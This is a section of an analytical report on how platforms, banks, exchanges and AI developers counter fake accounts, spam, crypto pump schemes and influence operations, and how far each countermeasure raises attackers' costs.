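Platforms can also limit how many people see a new account's posts. This costs platforms little, but an attacker can wait out the limit on thousands of accounts at once. Meta found a Russian network that had created some of its Facebook Pages months before Hungary's 2026 election and used them to post real news. Just before the campaign, the operators renamed the Pages all at once.

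Restarting the waiting period when an account changes its name would make such stockpiles less useful and reduce the value of the YouTube channels that change identity after a sale. It would also penalise a shop that rebrands, just as the original limit penalises a witness who joins to report a disaster.

Reddit plans to require a login even for reading, partly to curb automated traffic, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026). Campaigns would then need accounts to monitor the site as well as to post, but everyone else would also need an account to read.

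### Removing accounts in bulk

In the early 2010s, researchers bought about 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers for roughly $5,000, or about four cents each. They identified patterns in how each seller's software registered the accounts, then searched for other accounts with the same patterns and found millions. Working with Twitter, they estimated that the method found 95% of the sellers' accounts and that only about 58 of every million accounts it flagged were mistakes.

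Immediately after Twitter acted, 90% of the accounts the researchers bought arrived suspended, so a working account cost about 42 cents. Two weeks later, 50% arrived suspended and a working account cost about 8 cents. The sellers had adapted, but their customers were still paying twice as much as before Twitter acted.

The search cost Twitter very little per account, so it met the first condition. Its effect on attackers was large but brief, and agents that can vary how they register accounts might adapt in less than two weeks.

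The number of accounts a platform removes is a poor measure of the damage to attackers. X removed 42,000 AI chatbot accounts in July 2026, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). NATO's researchers found that an account on X costs 1.3 cents, so replacing them all would cost about €550. Reddit removes about 100,000 bot and spam accounts every day, according to Shopifreaks, which suggests that operators find them cheap to replace.

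### How card payments became a chokepoint for spam

In work published in 2011, 15 computer scientists studying email spam found a target that would cost sellers more to lose. They bought medicines, software and imitation watches advertised in spam and traced the services behind each sale, including the domain name, the web hosting and the bank that took the card payment. They judged each service by what losing it would cost the seller, counting both the price of a replacement and the sales missed in the meantime.

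Domain names cost under $1 in bulk and new hosting was easy to find, but banks were harder to replace. The 76 purchases with payment records went through only 13 banks, and three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods. Opening a new merchant account took days or weeks, and few banks would knowingly accept sellers who advertised through spam.

Targeting the banks that handle spammers' payments meets both conditions. One test purchase can identify an account that receives payments for a whole network of spammers, and the seller can't get another bank by sending more spam.

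Brand owners then tried this. They made test purchases and complained to the card networks, whose rules forbid banks to serve merchants that infringe trademarks or copyright. A follow-up study looked at merchant accounts that had stopped processing payments, and at what happened the next time the researchers tried to buy from the same sellers:

| Next purchase | Accounts without a complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
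|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks and seldom put them out of business. But changing banks was expensive, because a seller lost sales while it looked for a new bank, and its old bank often kept a reserve that could exceed $1 million. Several sellers of pirated software closed after brand owners pursued them from account to account. The comparison is imperfect because the brand owners chose whom to complain about.

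Some sellers tried to keep out test buyers by phoning customers or demanding identity documents. The checks also drove away real customers, and one marketer reported that only about 10% of orders were going through. Honest merchants can suffer too, because a nervous bank may drop lawful businesses in the same trade.

### Exchanges and pump organisers

A company-run crypto exchange is the closest equivalent of the spammers' bank. Bittrex banned pumps in November 2017, and Li, Shin and Wang used the ban to show that pumps had been lowering coins' prices and making the coins harder to trade. But enforcement was evidently incomplete, since Bittrex was the main exchange for two of the eight pump groups that La Morgia and colleagues followed until January 2019.

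An exchange could halt trading as soon as a detector raises an alarm. A halt after 25 seconds would protect people who hadn't yet bought, but it would trap members who had, and the organiser might already have sold. The exchange could also delay withdrawals for anyone who bought heavily just before the announcement. This would threaten the organiser's profit even after the pump was over, but some traders with innocent reasons for buying would have to wait for their money.

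Delisting thinly traded coins removes easy targets, but it also takes a market away from honest holders and the coins' developers. The exchange loses fees, and organisers can move to a less strict competitor. Delisting therefore works better if several exchanges do it together.

Fu and colleagues argue for targeting organisers rather than the accounts that trade in a pump, because banning accounts can block legitimate trades and organisers can recruit replacements. Since a few large groups seem to announce most public pumps, closing their channels could disrupt much of the activity. An organiser can open a new channel in minutes but then has to persuade thousands of people to join it.

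Fu and colleagues' model sometimes flags the wrong channel, so a person would have to check each case. This is feasible because there are only hundreds of suspected organisers, compared with millions of fake accounts. But the approach depends on Telegram's cooperation, and organisers can prepare by moving loyal members to a private group.

On a decentralised exchange, no company can halt a trade or delist a token. Defenders have to look for companies elsewhere in the process:

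- **Launch platforms** decide which tokens appear on their front pages. If pump.fun's ranking ignored trades between linked wallets, organisers would have much less reason to fake them. An organiser could respond by hiding the links better.
- **Wallet software** could simulate a purchase and a sale before a user buys a token, as Cernera and colleagues did in their study. This costs almost nothing per token and would expose many honeypots, though not those whose creators block sales only after people have bought.
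- **Exchanges that convert crypto into ordinary money** can freeze the proceeds, if investigators trace them in time.

A joint operation against scam centres in May 2026 shows the difference between attacking accounts and attacking money. Meta removed more than 1.4 million accounts, Pages and Groups, while the exchange Coinbase froze more than $3 million in cryptocurrency. At 8.6 euro cents each, the price of an ordinary fake Facebook account, replacing all the items Meta removed would cost about €120,000. The true cost was probably higher, because some of them must have had followers. A wrongful freeze is also much worse for an honest person than a wrongful account ban.

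### Sponsors who don't need customers

Influence operations have no sales for banks to process. Their money comes from sponsors, often through banks that foreign authorities can't control. Sanctions from the European Union and the United States did not stop the Social Design Agency.

Foreign services are easier to target. Meta's automatic blocking of Doppelganger's advertisements scales because software does the checking and the operators need new accounts to try again. But operators also look for gaps in the rules. The network in France and Spain avoided Meta's restrictions on political advertising by running patriotic advertisements with no political content. Once these had attracted real followers, the network posted political material to those followers for free.

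Cutting payments to accounts can deter people who manipulate for advertising income. X now uses its Grok AI system to remove from its revenue-sharing programme any accounts that solicit engagement, according to Hutchinson's *X updates its engagement bait detection* (2026). Schroeder and colleagues recommend denying revenue to content that malicious swarms spread and publishing audited figures on bot traffic. They warn that platforms may resist, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. These measures do not affect contractors paid by a government.

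A contractor that runs manipulation campaigns depends on its sponsor believing that they work. Publishing audience figures with each takedown, as Meta often does, makes it harder for the contractor to present getting caught as a success, as the Social Design Agency did. A sponsor who reads that its think tank had 200 followers might ask for its money back, unless it wanted alarming headlines.

### Measures on the AI

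Banning an account costs an AI developer little, since software does much of the monitoring. But an attacker can switch to an open-weight model, so bans can't cost them more than the switch would. Some attackers also don't pay for the accounts they lose. Anthropic describes criminals who stole companies' AI access keys and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Monitoring may be more valuable for early warning, as with the French agency's news sites. The drawback is that a company examines honest customers' private requests.

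A watermark is a hidden pattern that software adds to AI-generated text or pictures so that a detector can recognise them. Checking for one costs almost nothing, but someone who runs an open-weight model can switch off the software that adds it. Labels have a similar weakness. Reddit now puts an "App" label on accounts that use automation in permitted ways, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality*, but operators who want their accounts to pass as human won't ask for one.

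AI labels also seem to do little to make a message less persuasive, and labeling every AI-assisted post could cast suspicion on people who use AI to translate their own words.

Sharing indicators, such as the addresses and domains a campaign uses, scales better because many companies can use one company's discovery. Meta exchanges indicators with more than 95 partners. It used email addresses from a US centre that combats fraud against older people to find more than 2,000 accounts promoting investment and other scams. It used a set of advertising accounts from another partner to find a network of more than 10,000 accounts and other assets. In October 2026, Meta and 14 other technology companies joined police from ten countries in an operation against West African scam networks (Meta, *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown*, 2026).

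An indicator is useful only until the attacker changes it, and AI lets attackers change indicators faster. Anthropic found a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware, then rewrote the malware until the products no longer recognised it. Influence operators could do the same with domains and account details.

Companies gain more from sharing patterns that are hard to change. Scammers in Taiwan replaced blocked domains with slightly altered ones as fast as Meta could block them, until Meta began checking newly registered domains for the pattern they shared. Sharing can also harm honest users, because one company's mistake can lead other services to act against them, and they may not know what to appeal.

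### Review after publication

Human review is the countermeasure that most clearly fails to scale. The Social Design Agency, which had eight commentators, claimed to post 280,000 comments a day. Checking them at 30 seconds each would take about 290 people working eight-hour days.

Automated review scales, but so do its mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of content on Facebook and Instagram. That is a share of the hundreds of billions of items posted in a quarter, not of the items removed, so the upper limit is 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items posted. Late in 2025, a software bug briefly more than doubled the number of mistakes.

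The same publication counts more than 159 million scam advertisements that Meta removed in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Users reported the other 13 million or so before Meta removed them, and the count excludes any that Meta missed.

A fact-check can take hours to write, but attaching it to every copy of a claim costs a platform almost nothing. Fact-checking therefore scales against a single story repeated by a million accounts, but not against a million different stories, which AI makes much cheaper to produce. Software that compares meaning can still match reworded copies to an existing fact-check, but it may also attach the fact-check to posts that make a different point.

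Another approach is to help people check messages themselves. Sago, a free chatbot that Meta supports, lets people in Southeast Asia forward a suspicious message and get an assessment in more than 40 languages. Each check costs little, but Sago can help only people suspicious enough to ask.

### Displacement after takedowns

Meta concluded from its work against scams, influence operations and other threats that "disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". When police put pressure on scam compounds in Southeast Asia, signs of similar activity appeared in other countries. Meta's detection of fake celebrity endorsements helped cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%, but scammers switched to posing as doctors, soldiers and financial advisers. Doppelganger's operators set up several smaller campaigns.

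Meta replies that disruption still raises attackers' costs, and that defenders should try to raise the cost of rebuilding faster than attackers can absorb it. Schroeder and colleagues set the same goal for technical defences, which they don't expect to prevent manipulation completely. Evidence from Twitter's account sellers and the spammers' banks supports this, since both kept operating but paid more to do so.

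How much a takedown costs an operator depends on what the operator has to replace. AI makes it cheap to invent new personas, write another news site or translate a campaign for a different country, so takedowns that destroy only these things cost operators less each year. Replacing a channel with 70,000 members, a trusted local partner or $3 million in frozen funds remains expensive. Meta publishes how many accounts it removes and how many followers they had. The time operators take to win back an audience of the same size would be a better measure of the damage, but Meta does not publish it.
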